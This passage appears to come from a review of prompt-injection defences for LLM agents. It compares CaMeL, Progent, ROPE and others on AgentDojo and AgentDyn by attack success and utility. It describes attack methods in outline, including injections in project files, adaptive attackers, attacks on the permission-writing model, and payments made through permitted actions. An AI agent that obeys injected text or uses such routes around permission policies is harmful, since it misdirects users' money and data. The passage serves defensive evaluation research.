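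Their version of CaMeL differs even more from the original. They kept only the idea of a fixed policy, derived from the user's request, that blocks certain commands. The agent still read every file and command output, including the injections, before choosing its next command, so they tested a command filter rather than planning without reading.

Shell access also makes filtering harder. Several of INFUSE's attacks require only a change to a project file, which many legitimate coding tasks also require. A filter strict enough to prevent such edits would also block much of the user's work.

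The scoring may also disadvantage both controls. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, read each run and counted it as compromised if the agent acted on the injection, even partially. A blocked attempt could therefore count as a success for the attacker, although blocking such actions is Progent's purpose. Meta SecAlign's training reduces the number of attempts, so this measure captures its full effect. GPT-4o-mini also missed 24 of the 60 compromised runs in a hand-labelled sample.

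The program around the model also had a large effect on whether attacks succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against their simple shell agent and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents with more structured tools. With the same models, only 102 of 456 attacks succeeded again. Results from a simple shell agent may therefore be of little use for predicting how well a commercial product resists attacks, with or without an added defence.

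### The re-test of Progent

AgentDojo's named tools are closer to what Progent was built for, and its designers reported that it cut the attack success rate there from 39.9% to 1.0%. The June 2026 re-test by Narisetty and colleagues covered eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications and included one attack adapted to Progent. They ran the whole experiment three times. Utility in this table is the rate under attack:

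| Application | Attack success rate, undefended | Attack success rate, Progent | Attack success rate, Progent with adapted attack | Utility, undefended | Utility, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

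Progent was clearly worthwhile in banking, where it stopped most attacks without reducing utility. In the workspace application, it halved utility even though no attack had succeeded without it. The defended agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Narisetty and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, both to run the agent and to write the permissions. Progent's designers had used GPT-4o, so some of the lost utility may reflect poor permissions. The adapted attack targeted the model that writes the permissions, because injected text can't influence the code that enforces them. On average it did no better than the ordinary attack, but Narisetty and colleagues suspect that it was also less convincing to the agent, so its low success rate may partly reflect a weak attack.

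They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds agent security tools on the same principle as Progent, so they had a commercial interest in a good result. They still report the loss of utility and call their findings preliminary.

### An automated attacker against limits in code

Nasr and colleagues didn't try their adaptive attacks on any defence that enforces limits on actions in code. Ma and colleagues have since tested four such defences on 57 AgentDojo tasks. Their automated attacker could see only whether each injection succeeded, and it had six rounds to improve it. With GPT-4o-mini, it did as follows:

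| Defence | Utility, no attack | Attack success rate, fixed attack | Attack success rate, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack, but the automated attacker got past it more than a quarter of the time. DRIFT, which relies partly on a model's judgement during the run, was also weaker against the automated attacker. Attacks on CaMeL succeeded at most 1.8% of the time on each of the five models, but CaMeL reduced utility by 25 to 51 points. Progent reduced utility by 4 to 11 points, far less than on AgentDyn.

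Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user left the agent to decide. Without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded 43.3% of the time when the request specified everything, and 87.5% when the user delegated the choice of action, as in "do everything on my to-do list". Progent and DRIFT kept the rate below 11% in both cases. On many of the delegated tasks, they did this by allowing only read-only tools, so the agent could not have done what the user asked either.

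### How often plans have to change

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues ran Progent and their own defence, ROPE, on AgentDyn. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive argument, such as a payee, comes from untrusted text instead of the user, and it doesn't require a complete plan. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 43.3% of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent and 6.7% for Progent. The adaptive attack succeeded against ROPE 2.9% of the time.

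The loss of utility in practice depends on how many tasks resemble those in AgentDyn. If *d* is that share and the rest resemble Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo tasks, then:

utility = (1 − *d*) × AgentDojo utility + *d* × AgentDyn utility

| Share of AgentDyn-like tasks | Undefended | Progent | ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 59.6% |
| 20% | 62.7% | 51.9% | 56.3% |
| 50% | 56.7% | 35.0% | 51.5% |
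| 100% | 46.7% | 6.7% | 43.3% |

On these figures, ROPE completes more tasks than Progent if more than about 9% of the tasks resemble AgentDyn's. Nobody has measured that share in real use. Piet and colleagues judged that programs written in advance could handle WebArena's tasks, whereas Li and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that such programs would fail.

ROPE's result suggests that tracking where important values come from may reduce utility less than fixing the plan or the tools in advance. The advantage is smaller with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where ROPE reduced AgentDyn utility from 36.7% to 25.0%. ROPE's developers also helped create both AgentDyn and *AutoDojo*, so an independent team would need to repeat the test.

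### What a decisive test would need

Ma and colleagues used an attacker that mainly searched for better wording. They point out that rewording alone can't beat CaMeL or ROPE if the policies are correct. A stronger test would look for mistakes in the policies and for harm that the policies allow.

Narisetty and colleagues propose an attacker who knows the exact policy and has time to optimise against it. The attacker would also try to make untrusted data appear trusted, mislead the person who approves actions, and obtain private data through side channels such as timing. They single out attacks that use only actions the agent is permitted to take. These are probably the most important to test, because a tool call that pays the wrong person can look exactly like one that pays the right person.

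Such a test is difficult to run fairly. *Evolution Under Fire* left CaMeL out of one of its benchmarks because fitting CaMeL's interpreter and policies into the common test set-up would have meant replacing the core of the defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies partly because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary and affected the results. The designers of each defence could check how it was adapted for the test, while somebody else writes the policies and labels without knowing where the attacks will appear.

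The tasks should include both predictable requests and ones that change midway, in roughly the proportions real users produce. Narisetty and colleagues would also count how often the agent asks a person for approval. AgentDyn doesn't let the agent ask, so it can't distinguish a defence that needs one quick confirmation from one that can't do the task at all.

The number of attacks also matters. Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo test had 389 pairs. If that many independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This limit applies only to attacks of the same kind. For an agent that makes payments, testers would need many more attempts, and would have to check both that the agent stayed within its permissions and that the money reached the right account.
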